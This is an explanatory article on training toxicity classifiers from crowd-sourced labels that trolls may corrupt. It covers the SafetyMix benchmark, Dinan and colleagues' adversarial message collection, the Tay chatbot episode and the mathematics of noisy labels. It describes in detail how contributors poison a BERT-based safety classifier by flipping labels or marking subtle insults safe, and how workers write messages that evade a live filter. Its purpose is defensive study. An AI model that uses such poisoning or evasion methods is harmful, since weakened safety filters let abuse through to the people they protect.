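# Training toxicity classifiers on crowd-sourced conversations when some contributors are trolls

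## What a toxicity classifier learns from public conversations

A toxicity classifier is a model that labels each message in a conversation as safe or unsafe (toxic). Forums use these models to find abusive comments, and chatbot developers use them to screen both what people write to a bot and what the bot writes back. The model learns what counts as toxic from a large set of messages that people have labelled. Developers can pay for these labelled messages or collect them from the public, for instance by letting a chatbot's users rate messages as they chat. Some members of the public label messages wrongly, either through carelessness or to sabotage the model.

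A contributor is anyone who supplies messages, labels or both (research papers mostly write "user"). A helper is a contributor who labels correctly and in good faith, and a troll is one whose labels or messages corrupt the training data. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta AI (2022) studied how much damage trolls do and whether a developer can find their data before training on it. They used a benchmark called SafetyMix and conversations from the public chatbot BlenderBot 3.

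### Messages, context and labels

A training example consists of a message, a label and sometimes the context (the earlier turns of the conversation). Context can determine whether a message is toxic. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "Yes, you should definitely do it!", which is harmless on its own but cruel as a reply to someone who has asked whether to hurt themselves.

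The classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the message is unsafe. The developer sets a threshold, often 0.5, and the system treats anything above it as unsafe. Dinan and colleagues built their classifier on BERT, a language model that had already learned general English from a large body of text. They added one layer that uses BERT's internal representation of a message to classify it as safe or unsafe, then trained the whole network on labelled examples.

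That adjustment works by reducing the loss. For a single example the usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. Suppose the model gives an insult a probability of 0.9 of being unsafe. If the contributor marked it unsafe, the loss is −ln 0.9, about 0.11, and training changes little. If the contributor marked it safe, the loss is −ln 0.1, about 2.30, and the next adjustment pushes the model towards rating this insult and others like it as safe. The calculation uses the contributor's label even when that label is wrong. If ten copies of one insult are in the training data, seven marked unsafe and three marked safe, the total loss is lowest when the model gives the insult a probability of 0.7 of being unsafe, whether the three were mistakes or sabotage. A developer who then tests the model against labels from the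 same contributors will give it a better score for reproducing their errors.

### Counting the mistakes

A false positive is a safe message that the classifier marks unsafe, and a false negative is an unsafe message that it marks safe. Accuracy, the share of all messages the classifier labels correctly, summarizes both errors in one number, but it is very misleading when unsafe messages are rare.

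Ju and colleagues test their classifiers on 1,000 messages, 900 safe and 100 unsafe. A classifier that marks every message safe is 90% accurate but catches none of the unsafe messages. A classifier that wrongly flags 90 safe messages and misses 10 unsafe ones is also 90% accurate, but it catches 90 of the 100 unsafe messages.

Balanced error, the average of the error rates on safe and unsafe messages, distinguishes the two classifiers. The one that passes every message has a balanced error of (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%, the same as tossing a coin, while the useful one has (10% + 10%) / 2 = 10%. Ju and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is 100% minus balanced error.

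Dinan and colleagues use another measure, F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe messages that the classifier flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only the most blatant cases. The useful classifier above flags 180 messages, 90 of them correctly, which gives a precision of 50%, a recall of 90% and an F1 of 64%. Its F1 is this low despite a balanced error of 10% because safe messages are so numerous that wrongly flagging 10% of them produces as many false alarms as there are correct catches. Unlike balanced error, F1 depends on the mix of safe and unsafe messages in the test, so the two scores cannot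 be compared directly.

Dinan and colleagues prefer the F1 of the offensive class (their word for unsafe), because an average weighted by class size mostly reflects performance on safe messages, which are the majority and easy to classify. On a test where their first classifier missed every offensive message, it scored 0 on offensive-class F1 and 84.6% on weighted F1.

### Why developers turn to the public

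Paid labelling is expensive, and Ju and colleagues add that the pool of available workers may be limited. They also argue that public conversations are a better match for real use, because users choose what to send to a public chatbot, whereas researchers who commission a dataset decide what people in it talk about. A bot that stays online can also keep collecting messages, so its developer can keep improving it after release.

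A developer who trains a classifier on public conversations gives up control over who contributes. Paid workers receive instructions, and a second worker can check the first one's answers. Visitors to a public chatbot may be engaged and careful, click at random, or want to do harm, and Ju and colleagues expect any open deployment to attract all three kinds.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the usual cautionary example. Microsoft released it on Twitter on March 23, 2016, with the persona of a 19-year-old girl, and shut it down within 24 hours because it was posting racist, sexist and anti-Semitic messages. The company's explanation then changed. *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (Snopes, 2016) quotes an emailed statement that called Tay "a machine learning project" and said its inappropriate responses came from its learning. *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017)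 reproduces another emailed statement, which blamed a coordinated effort by some users "to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On March 25, Peter Lee published Microsoft's fuller account, *Learning from Tay's introduction*. He wrote that Microsoft had filtered and stress-tested the bot before release, but that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability, and that the company took full responsibility for not foreseeing this. The passages that Miller and colleagues quote do not identify the vulnerability.

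The evidence that Tay learned hate speech from trolls and then repeated it is weaker than people often suggest when they retell the story. The *Case Studies Page* of the Adversarial Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems, lists the episode as "Tay Poisoning" and gives Lee's post as its only source. Microsoft did intend Tay to learn from its conversations. One of its researchers, Kati London, had told BuzzFeed News, in *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*, that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it. But BuzzFeed News also found that many of the most glaring posts came from a "repeat after me" game, in which Tay needed no learning to post back whatever a user had typed.

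Other posts are harder to explain that way. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, Microsoft had built Tay's language ability from anonymized public data and material by professional comedians. The answer may have come from that material or from that day's conversations, and Microsoft's quoted statements don't establish which.

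Tay is weak evidence about what false labels do to a classifier, because it also generated text and nobody was giving it safe and unsafe labels. It is much better evidence about how the public treats a chatbot. Within hours, people on the message boards 4chan and 8chan had joined in the abuse, although BuzzFeed News noted that similar Microsoft bots in China and Japan had not met anything like it. Miller and colleagues suggest that Tay might have avoided the worst of the abuse if Microsoft had programmed it to weigh the credibility of the people writing to it.

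### Honest attackers

Much of the later work on trolls uses a dataset that Dinan and colleagues built with paid workers. They told the workers to treat a message as offensive if it would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with someone they had just met online, and they collected such messages in two ways.

For the standard collection, the researchers asked for offensive messages and gathered 3,000. A standard message is one written without trying to fool a classifier.

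For the adversarial collection, workers deliberately wrote messages that would be hard for a live classifier to label correctly. The researchers had first trained this classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. A worker scored a point for each message that the worker considered offensive and the classifier marked safe, with two attempts at each of five points. After 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the classifier on them, and in the next round workers had to get past both the original and the new version. The average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

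The safe messages came from recorded chit-chat between pairs of people getting to know each other. Two workers independently confirmed that each one was safe, and the researchers mixed in nine for every offensive message. Nobody wrote safe messages designed to look offensive, so the dataset tests classifiers for false negatives much harder than for false positives.

Workers who had to get offensive messages past a classifier rarely swore. Words from a list of common English obscenities appeared in 18.2% of the standard offensive messages, but in only 2.6%, 1.5% and 1.2% of those from the three adversarial rounds. A filter that relied on the list would have missed more than four in five of even the standard messages. Instead of swearing, workers in the adversarial rounds used negation, figures of speech such as "snakes hiding in the grass", and remarks that only a reader with some knowledge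 of the world would find insulting. In a blind comparison of 100 standard messages and 100 from the first adversarial round, annotators found figurative language in 11% and 19% respectively.

Dinan and colleagues then trained one model on the standard messages and another on the adversarial messages, adding the Wikipedia comments to both training sets. The table gives each model's F1 for the offensive class on each kind of test.

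| Training data | Wikipedia test | Standard test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments only | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Wikipedia and standard messages | 82.1 | 88.0 | 41.8 |
| Wikipedia and adversarial messages | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |

The Wikipedia classifier scores zero by design, because a message entered the adversarial collection only if that classifier had missed it. The main result is the gap between standard training, at 41.8, and adversarial training, at 67.6. Judging by the precision and recall for each round, the model with standard training caught 86 of the 300 offensive messages in the adversarial test and raised 26 false alarms among 2,700 safe ones. The model with adversarial training caught 195 and raised 82. Their balanced errors were roughly 36% and 19%. The standard model also caught fewer offensive messages as the attacks grew more refined, with 58 of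 100 in the first round, 20 in the second and 8 in the third.

On standard messages, the adversarially trained model found more of the offensive ones than the comparison model did (91.7% recall against 85.3%). Its F1 was lower, however, because it was wrong more often when it flagged a message (77.0% precision against 90.8%).

The adversarially trained classifier was also vulnerable in conversation. When Dinan and colleagues let workers reply to snippets of chit-chat, the average score against it went back up to 2.89. One worker answered a person who loved reading with "reading the menu doesnt count". Models the researchers trained on such replies reached an F1 of 66.4 with the earlier turns as input and 59.0 without them.

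All these workers attacked the classifier, but they were honest with the researchers. The researchers asked for offensive messages, so every successful attack came with a correct label, which made it useful for repairing the model. A lazy worker could have cheated by submitting a harmless message for a point, but points did not affect pay, and Dinan and colleagues report that the messages from both collections were clearly offensive.

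A troll can write the same insult and label it safe. Suppose the classifier gives that insult a 0.05 probability of being unsafe. With the honest label, the loss is about 3.0, and training strongly corrects the mistake. With the troll's label, the loss is about 0.05 because the classifier appears to be right already, and training reinforces the mistake. To study this kind of contributor under controlled conditions, Ju and colleagues built SafetyMix by dividing Dinan's messages among invented contributors and falsifying some of the labels.

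## How bad contributors corrupt the data

A troll who chats with a bot and rates the messages controls both which messages enter the training set and how they are labelled. One contributor might send "I baked bread this morning" and mark it unsafe, which is a false label on an ordinary message. Another might send fifty insults that all mention bicycles and mark every one unsafe. Those labels are correct, but a classifier trained on the messages may still learn to treat the word "bicycle" as a sign of toxicity. A developer who checks only for false labels will catch the first contributor but not the second.

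The trolls in SafetyMix all rely on false labels, and some of them also choose messages that make those labels more harmful.

### Labels as a transition matrix

A transition matrix describes a contributor's labelling habits by giving the probability of each reported label for each true label. With two labels it has four entries:

| | Reported safe | Reported unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Truly safe | 1 − p | p |
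| Truly unsafe | q | 1 − q |

Here p is the chance that the contributor marks a safe message unsafe, and q is the chance that they mark an unsafe message safe. Each row of the matrix adds up to 1, so p and q determine the whole matrix. The next table gives the matrix for five kinds of contributor, one per row.

| Labeller | Safe → safe | Safe → unsafe | Unsafe → safe | Unsafe → unsafe | 1 − p − q |
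|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Full flipper | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 80% flipper | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Random labeller | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Marks everything safe | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the chance that the labeller marks an unsafe message unsafe, minus the chance that they mark a safe one unsafe. The further this score is from zero, the more informative their labels are. A full flipper scores −1, but their labels are as informative as a helper's to a developer who knows they are flipping, because reversing every label recovers the truth. Reversing an 80% flipper's labels makes 80% of them correct. No such correction works for the random labeller or the person who marks everything safe, because their mix of labels doesn't depend on the message. A developer who identifies these labellers can only discard their labels or pay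 someone to redo them.

A contributor's matrix does not determine how many of their labels are false. If a share u of their messages is unsafe, the false-label rate among them is

(1 − u) × p + u × q

For someone who marks everything safe, p is 0 and q is 1, so the rate of false labels is u. If a tenth of their messages are unsafe, a tenth of their labels are false. If all of their messages are unsafe, all of their labels are false, although the matrix hasn't changed.

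When two groups send the same kinds of message in equal numbers, the matrix for the combined data is the average of their matrices. An even mix of helpers and 80% flippers gives p = q = 0.4, so 60% of the labels on any kind of message are correct, and a classifier with enough examples could in principle still learn the right answer. An even mix of helpers and full flippers gives p = q = 0.5, and no amount of data would help, because the flippers' labels exactly cancel the helpers'.

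The matrix also rests on the assumption that a labeller's chance of being wrong depends only on whether the message is truly safe or unsafe. A labeller who is honest except about sarcastic insults violates this assumption. A developer would need two matrices for that labeller, one for sarcastic messages and one for everything else.

### The seven contributor types

Ju and colleagues define seven types of contributor by the messages they send and how they label them. The helper sends standard messages, both safe and unsafe, and labels them all correctly. A helper might mark "The buses are late again" safe and "You're a fool" unsafe. These examples help the classifier label plain language correctly, but they help little with subtle insults, because helpers do not send adversarial messages.

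The basic bad contributor in the benchmark is called a "troll", or a "plain troll" here to distinguish it from trolls in general. Plain trolls send the same standard messages as helpers but flip a set percentage of the labels, 80% by default. One might mark "I baked bread this morning" unsafe and "You're a fool" safe. This pushes the classifier towards both flagging small talk and letting insults through. At the default rate, a fifth of the labels stay correct, which makes the troll slightly harder to detect.

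A master troll flips labels at the same rate but takes messages from the adversarial collection. For example, one might send "A doorstop would give better advice than you" and mark it safe. The flipped labels again push the classifier toward errors in both directions, and they should especially hurt its ability to recognize insults without swear words.

Plain and master trolls differ in only about one message in ten, so any difference between them in an experiment has to come from those messages. Dinan and colleagues filled both collections with the same kind of safe chit-chat. A master troll who draws messages in the collection's proportions therefore sends about nine ordinary safe messages for every subtle insult, while a plain troll sends nine for every plainer insult.

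The lazy troll sends standard messages and labels carelessly. Someone who clicks without reading might mark both "My sister plays the violin" and "You're a fool" unsafe, getting one right by accident. Ju and colleagues describe a set percentage of these labels as "noisy". If that means a coin toss decides the label in 80% of cases, a lazy troll is wrong 40% of the time, half as often as a plain troll. Random labels push the classifier's probabilities closer to 0.5 for everything. A lazy troll may have no malice, but the benchmark counts this behaviour as trolling because of its effect on the data.

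Safe trolls mark every message safe, which pushes the classifier towards missing toxic messages because they might approve "You're a fool". Unsafe trolls mark every message unsafe, perhaps including "Thanks, see you at lunch", which pushes it towards false alarms. Both use a mixture of standard and adversarial messages. On a live service, someone who wanted abuse to get through would behave like a safe troll, while someone who wanted to make the filter too irritating to use would behave like an unsafe troll.

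The gaslight troll sends only adversarial unsafe messages and marks them all safe. For example, it might send "Your singing could clear a theatre faster than a fire alarm" and mark it safe. This troll has the same transition matrix as the safe troll and differs only in its choice of messages. It pushes the classifier towards missing toxic messages, especially subtle ones. Nobody in the training data directly contradicts it either, because helpers never send a subtle insult with the correct label.

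### The same number of trolls, very different data

The distortion these habits cause depends heavily on how rare unsafe messages are. The example below gives the expected numbers for 200 messages, 100 from helpers and 100 from trolls of a single type. It assumes that a tenth of everyone's messages are unsafe, except for the gaslight troll's, which all are, and that the lazy troll is wrong 40% of the time.

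| Troll type | False labels out of 200 | Unsafe messages marked safe | Correct "unsafe" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain or master troll | 80 | 8 of 20 | 12 of 84 |
| Lazy troll | 40 | 4 of 20 | 16 of 52 |
| Safe troll | 10 | 10 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| Unsafe troll | 90 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 110 |
| Gaslight troll | 100 | 100 of 110 | 10 of 10 |

Trolls make up half the contributors in every row, but the false-label rate ranges from 5% to 50%. The proportion of trolls is therefore a poor guide to the state of a dataset unless we also know what the trolls did.

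Plain trolls flip safe and unsafe labels at the same rate, but they corrupt the unsafe class far more because safe messages are nine times as common. In a set of 200 messages with 80 false labels, 72 of the false labels mark safe messages as unsafe. As a result, only 12 of the 84 messages labeled unsafe are actually unsafe.

The safe troll gives the fewest false labels and is also the hardest to tell from a helper. If each troll sends ten messages, and each message has a one-in-ten chance of being unsafe, about 35% of safe trolls (0.9 to the tenth power) would send no unsafe messages. All of their labels would be correct, so no method could identify them from their labels, but they would also do no harm.

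### How SafetyMix is built

SafetyMix applies these definitions in a small dataset. Each invented contributor supplies about ten messages, with a standard deviation of two, so most supply between six and fourteen. The training set has 200 messages from roughly 20 contributors, half of whom are trolls. Another 24 messages form the validation set, which a developer uses to choose between versions of a model during training. The test set has the 900 safe and 100 unsafe messages already described, all with correct labels.

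Two hundred messages is very few. Dinan and colleagues trained on 24,000 from one collection alone. SafetyMix can work with so few because its classifier starts from a network already trained on Reddit text, according to the training commands that Ju and colleagues released. The small size still matters for interpreting the results. With p and q both at 0.4, correct labels outnumber false ones by three to two on average, and that majority would show in a large dataset. But in 200 messages, of which perhaps 20 are unsafe, false labels can easily outnumber correct ones by chance for a particular kind of insult.

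The same commands load "positive" and "negative" examples as two separate sources. If training gives the two sources equal weight, each message with the rarer label counts for more. In the safe-troll row above, 10 messages are labeled "unsafe" and 190 "safe", so each "unsafe" message would count 19 times as much as each "safe" one. The safe troll's ten false labels would lose most of their effect, because the ten insults that helpers labeled correctly would outweigh them. Equal weighting would not weaken unsafe trolls in this way, since their false labels make "unsafe" the more common label. The developer's choice of class weights can therefore change which troll looks most dangerous.

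The benchmark's validation labels are noisy too, which is realistic because a developer who collects all labels from the public has no clean set to hold back unless somebody pays to check one. The released commands keep the version of the model with the highest validation accuracy, so false labels can affect that choice as well as the training. Suppose that 12 of the 24 validation messages come from gaslight trolls and 12 from helpers, and that one of the helpers' messages is unsafe. A model that marked everything safe would match 23 of the 24 labels, an accuracy of 96%. A perfect classifier would match only 12, because the gaslight trolls' labels are all false, so the developer would keep the model that marks everything safe.

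Even with honest labels, a set of 24 messages would give only a crude measure of accuracy. Each message changes the result by about four percentage points. For a model whose true accuracy is 80%, the measured accuracy would have a standard error of about eight points, so two models would have to differ a great deal for the set to distinguish them reliably.

The test set is much larger, but it has only 100 unsafe messages, which limits its precision. If a classifier misses 20% of them, the standard error on that figure is four percentage points, which contributes two points of uncertainty to the balanced error. Small differences between filtering methods are therefore somewhat uncertain, although comparisons between methods are less noisy than the individual scores because all methods are tested on the same messages.

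### Which messages went into it

Published descriptions of SafetyMix differ on the size of the message pool it draws from. Ju and colleagues describe a pool of 30,000 messages, half standard and half adversarial, with 10% unsafe. They attribute it to Dinan and colleagues, who report 30,000 messages for each of the two collections (24,000 for training, 3,000 for validation and 3,000 for testing), or 60,000 in all. Ju and colleagues may have used half of each collection or mistaken the size of one for the total.

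The documentation of ParlAI, the open-source toolkit through which Meta released both datasets, contains a second conflict. *Tasks*, ParlAI's catalogue of datasets, lists SafetyMix as based on Bot Adversarial Dialogue, a different collection in which the classifier judges messages in the context of a conversation. This looks like a mistake, because the benchmark's project page gives the 2019 data as the source, and the division into standard and adversarial messages matches how Dinan and colleagues collected that data.

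ParlAI's *Releases* lists the SafetyMix code under version 1.7.0, and the project page refers users to build.py for the noise level and other settings. Neither document explains the missing 30,000 messages. The gap probably has little effect on the results, since training, validation and testing together use 1,224 messages, about 4% of even the smaller pool. It would matter more to someone building a much larger version, because they would have either 3,000 or 6,000 unsafe messages available.

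### How far the design can be trusted

One large advantage of simulation over data from the public is that the researchers know which contributors are trolls and what every correct label is, because they falsified the labels themselves. They can count exactly how many trolls a filter catches and compare the filter with oracle removal, in which someone who knows who the trolls are deletes their data. Doing this with real conversations would require paying people to check them first.

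Helpers and trolls differ more clearly in SafetyMix than they do among real people. A SafetyMix helper never makes a mistake, while a plain troll with ten messages gets eight wrong on average and has a more than 99% chance of getting at least half wrong. Hardly anyone falls between the two groups, because the data includes no honest people who misread a joke or hold a stricter view of what is rude. This ought to favour contributor-level filters, which judge people by several messages at once. Good results on SafetyMix therefore don't establish that a filter can tell a careless helper from a cautious troll.

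The benchmark also assembles each invented contributor from messages that many paid workers wrote, so ten messages from one "troll" need not share a topic, vocabulary or target. A real troll may send slight variations of the same joke all afternoon, which could make them easier to recognise but could also concentrate the damage on one part of what the classifier has learned. The two collections also leave out earlier turns of a conversation, so SafetyMix has no troll who answers a painful confession with a reply that looks harmless on its own and labels that reply safe.

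SafetyMix also has no honest attackers like those in Dinan's study. In the master and gaslight settings, trolls write every adversarial insult, so distrusting anyone who writes subtle insults would work well on the benchmark. A developer who did this to improve a classifier would discard the kind of examples that did most to repair Dinan's models.

Each SafetyMix message has a single label, given by the person who sent it. This matches a chatbot whose users rate their own conversations, but it rules out checking labels by asking several people about the same message. If each label had an independent 20% chance of being false, the majority of three would be wrong only about 10% of the time. Majority voting is therefore an easy way to reduce errors from careless contributors, but it doesn't solve the problem of trolls who coordinate, because their false labels aren't independent. SafetyMix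 can't be used to measure how much a filter adds for a developer who already uses majority voting.

The benchmark also runs only one troll type at a time, while a real crowd would contain several. Safe and unsafe trolls have opposite effects and might partly cancel out, while gaslight trolls could add subtle insults to data in which lazy trolls had already made the labels less reliable. A method that does well against each type separately may do worse against a mixture, particularly if settings that work well against one type work badly against another.

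The choice of test messages is the most serious weakness. All 1,000 are standard messages, and Dinan and colleagues found that success on those poorly predicts success on adversarial ones. The two kinds of insult differ in both target and wording. When annotators examined 100 of each, they classed 60% of the standard messages as bullying, compared with 28% of the adversarial ones. Messages aimed at a protected class, such as an ethnic or religious group, made up 16% of the standard sample and 25% of the adversarial sample. Adversarial insults also used negation about twice as often (23% against 12%) and more often required knowledge of the world to understand (14% against 8%).

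A gaslight troll teaches the classifier that subtle insults are safe, but the test contains only plainer ones. Any rise in test error is therefore a side effect that has spread from subtle insults to plain ones. A classifier could lose almost all its ability to recognise veiled abuse and still score respectably if it caught insults like "You're a fool". For the same reason, SafetyMix probably understates the harm from master trolls, and a filter that removed their data might be more effective than its score suggests.

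## How error rises with the share of false labels

Ju and colleagues first trained the SafetyMix classifier on every message, using the label its contributor had given it. When all the contributors were helpers, the balanced error was 4%. As the researchers increased the share of false labels, the error rose steadily, reaching about 50%, or chance, when half the labels were false.

The false-label rate varies along that curve. In a separate comparison, Ju and colleagues fixed the troll share (the fraction of contributors who are trolls) at one half and varied the type of troll. The last column of the table below repeats the counts from the earlier example, in which a tenth of ordinary messages are unsafe.

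| Troll type | Balanced error | Expected false labels out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain troll | 31% | 80 |
| Master troll | 29% | 80 |
| Unsafe troll | 22% | 90 |
| Safe troll | 21% | 10 |
| Gaslight troll | 21% | 100 |
| Lazy troll | 16% | 40 |

The share of false labels predicts the error poorly. Gaslight trolls make half of all labels false. Flipping labels at random at that rate reduces the classifier to guessing, but with gaslight trolls the error is only 21%, because their false labels are all on subtle insults, which the test doesn't include. Safe trolls cause the same error with perhaps a tenth as many false labels.

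Removing all the trolls' data, with perfect knowledge of who the trolls were, brought the error down to between 4% and 8%. About 100 helper messages remain whatever the trolls were doing, so much of that spread is probably due to chance in which messages were left. Gaps of a point or two in the table therefore mean little. Losing half the data raised the error by at most four points, while training on the trolls' half as well raised it by between 12 and 27. A filter can therefore discard quite a few good messages and still lower the error if it catches most of the trolls.

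### Why random flips need not change the right answer

Take p and q from the transition matrix, the chances that a contributor marks a safe message unsafe and an unsafe one safe. Some messages are ambiguous, so let t be the probability that a given message is truly unsafe. Its label will read "unsafe" with probability

(1 − q) × t + p × (1 − t) = p + (1 − p − q) × t

When the flip rates p and q are both 0.4, a message that is certainly an insult gets the label "unsafe" 60% of the time, and harmless small talk gets it 40% of the time. The false labels move every message's probability of being labeled "unsafe" into the range from 0.4 to 0.6, but they do not change the order of the messages. A threshold of 0.5 still separates the same two groups, so a classifier that learned these probabilities exactly would make the same decisions as one trained on perfect labels. This holds whenever p and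 q are equal and below 0.5.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) show in *Learning with Noisy Labels* that when p and q differ, the best threshold moves from 0.5 to (1 + p − q) / 2, as long as p and q add up to less than 1. An even mix of helpers and safe trolls has p = 0 and q = 0.5, so the threshold should drop to 0.25. If the developer leaves it at 0.5, a message that is certainly an insult scores exactly at the threshold. The classifier might then miss half of the insults and flag no safe messages, for a balanced error of 25%. With unsafe trolls, small talk scores at the threshold instead, and the classifier might flag half of it, for the same balanced error.

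The measured errors for those two types were 21% and 22%, so a badly placed threshold may cause much of the damage. If so, a developer could repair it by moving the threshold, without deleting anyone's data. Natarajan and colleagues get the same effect by penalizing mistakes on one label more heavily than mistakes on the other. They tune that weight as a single setting rather than measuring p and q.

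They also show how to correct the loss when the flip rates are known. With both rates at 0.4, the corrected loss is three times the loss for the reported label minus twice the loss for the opposite label. For the earlier insult, which the model rates 0.9 unsafe, the loss is 0.11 with the right label and 2.30 with the wrong one. The corrected losses are −4.29 and 6.70. Averaged over the 60% of labels that are right and the 40% that are wrong, they come to 0.11, the same as the original loss with the right label.

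The corrected loss is right on average, but its individual values swing by 11 when the true loss is only about 0.1, so it takes many examples to even them out. The swings come from dividing by 1 − p − q, which is 0.2 here. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) derives the same divisor by inverting the transition matrix. The correction is undefined only when the divisor is zero, but it becomes useless in practice well before that.

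### Balanced error when the labels are wrong

Without trusted data, a developer can count a classifier's mistakes only against the contributors' labels. Let a be the share of messages marked unsafe that are actually safe, and b the share of messages marked safe that are actually unsafe. Let M be the classifier's real miss rate on unsafe messages and F its real false-alarm rate on safe ones.

Among the messages marked unsafe, a fraction 1 − a really are unsafe, and the classifier misses M of those. The other fraction a are safe, and the classifier correctly leaves 1 − F of them unflagged, which the developer counts as misses. The apparent miss rate is therefore

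(1 − a) × M + a × (1 − F)

and by the same reasoning the apparent false-alarm rate is

(1 − b) × F + b × (1 − M)

Averaging the two and rearranging gives

noisy balanced error − 1/2 = (1 − a − b) × (true balanced error − 1/2)

Suppose a share a of the conversations labelled toxic are not toxic, and a share b of those labelled non-toxic are toxic. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves that any classifier's balanced error measured on these labels is (1 − a − b) times its true balanced error, plus (a + b)/2. The paper credits Blum and Mitchell (1998) with an earlier proof for constant flip rates. If a and b are both 0.4, a classifier with a true balanced error of 10% has a measured error of 42%, and one with 20% has a measured error of 44%, so the better classifier still has the lower measured error. If a and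 b add up to 1, every classifier has a measured error of 50%. If they add up to more than 1, the ranking reverses, and a developer who picks the classifier with the lowest measured error gets the worst one.

Below that point, a developer can use balanced error to choose between classifiers without knowing how many labels are false. Menon and colleagues show that few other measures allow this. Accuracy generally does not, which is why a model that marked everything safe scored higher than a perfect classifier in the earlier example of 24 validation messages. On the same labels, the first model has a balanced error of 50% and the perfect classifier 26%. The developer would therefore have chosen the perfect classifier, although that choice would depend on a single message marked unsafe.

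The formula requires that false labels fall at random within each class. Gaslight trolls violate this because they mislabel only subtle insults. Suppose the example included a third model that catches plain insults but misses every subtle one. Its predictions would match all 24 labels, so its apparent balanced error would be zero, lower than the perfect classifier's.

### Half trolls and 200 messages

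When half the contributors are plain trolls at the default setting, p and q are both 0.4, but a and b also depend on how common unsafe messages are. The table compares two sets of 200 messages, one in which half are unsafe and one in which a tenth are.

| | Half unsafe | A tenth unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Marked unsafe | 100 | 84 |
| Truly unsafe among these | 60 | 12 |
| Marked safe | 100 | 116 |
| Truly unsafe among these | 40 | 8 |
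| a | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| b | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| 1 − a − b | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| How a true gap of 10 points appears | 2 points | 0.7 points |

Neither Ju and colleagues nor Menon and colleagues report these figures, which are simple arithmetic from the benchmark's default settings and the formula.

When half the messages are unsafe, a false-label rate of 40% shrinks every measured difference between classifiers to a fifth of its real size. Random sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of messages, so a developer needs roughly 1 / 0.2², or 25, times as much data to see the smaller difference as clearly as before. The data needed rises very quickly as the false-label rate approaches one half. By the same calculation, a rate of 20% requires about three times as much data, 30% about six times and 45% a hundred times.

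When a tenth of the messages are unsafe, the same calculation gives a multiple of about 180. That overstates the problem somewhat, because the noisy labels put 84 messages in the unsafe group instead of the 20 that clean labels would, and a larger group gives a steadier average. Allowing for this lowers the multiple to roughly 70.

If 40% of the labels are false, a perfect classifier would have an apparent error of 40%. If 46% are false, its apparent error would be 46%. On 200 messages, a classifier that guesses would average 50%, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. The perfect classifier is therefore nearly three standard errors better than guessing at 40% false labels, but only about one standard error better at 46%, a difference that luck could easily produce.

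It is unclear which column describes SafetyMix. The message pool is 10% unsafe, which suggests the second, but the released commands do not show whether their separate positive and negative sources follow the true labels or the reported ones. If they follow the true labels and training draws equally from each source, the first column applies. Drawing equally by reported label would not balance safe and unsafe messages, because 72 of the 84 messages marked unsafe would still be safe.

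A measured error of 31% fits the first column better, since 12 real insults among 84 examples labeled as insults is very little to learn from. But because the network was already trained on Reddit, it may need only a little evidence to match the patterns it already represents to the right labels. In that case, the arithmetic is too pessimistic for both columns.

### Measurements on larger datasets

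If a shortage of data explains much of SafetyMix's curve, the same share of false labels should raise error less in classifiers trained on more examples. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports such a test on Yelp reviews. The researchers flipped some of the reviews' positive and negative labels, then fine-tuned three language models on them (continued the models' training on the new task). The table gives each model's error on correctly labelled reviews.

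| Model | Clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 8.7% | 9.3% | 11.2% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 5.6% | 9.3% | 18.4% | 42.3% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 5.9% | 8.4% | 4.9% | 14.9% |

Errors stay fairly low with 20% of labels flipped and rise sharply by 40%, as the squared penalty would suggest. The increase varies widely between models. At 40%, Qwen2 performed close to chance, while the smaller and older GPT-2 did much better. Llama-2 did best with 30% of its labels flipped. This is hard to explain except as variation between runs, so the other individual figures may be unreliable too.

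The researchers trained all of GPT-2's parameters but only small added components in the other two models. To check whether this mattered, they trained GPT-2 the second way, and its accuracy with 40% false labels barely changed, from 75.5% to 73.9%. They also added typing errors to the reviews while leaving the labels correct. Even at the 40% setting, this lowered each model's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Garbled messages from careless contributors are evidently much less of a problem than their wrong labels.

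In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) trained a 395-million-parameter model on 2,818 messages to sort customer requests into named options. Its accuracy with clean labels was 86.9%. Random errors in 10% of the labels made no detectable difference, although the results are consistent with a loss of up to 1.7 points. Errors in 20% of the labels lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, and errors in 40% lowered it by 8.7 points.

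A 40% rate of false labels does less damage when many of the questions have more than two answers than it does in a safe/unsafe task. With twelve options, random errors give each wrong answer less than 4% of the labels, while the right one keeps 60%. With two options, all 40% go to the same wrong answer. Khan and Misri came closer to the two-option case by always replacing a label with the option the model was most likely to confuse it with. At a rate of 20%, these errors lowered performance by 7.4 points, more than twice as much as random ones.

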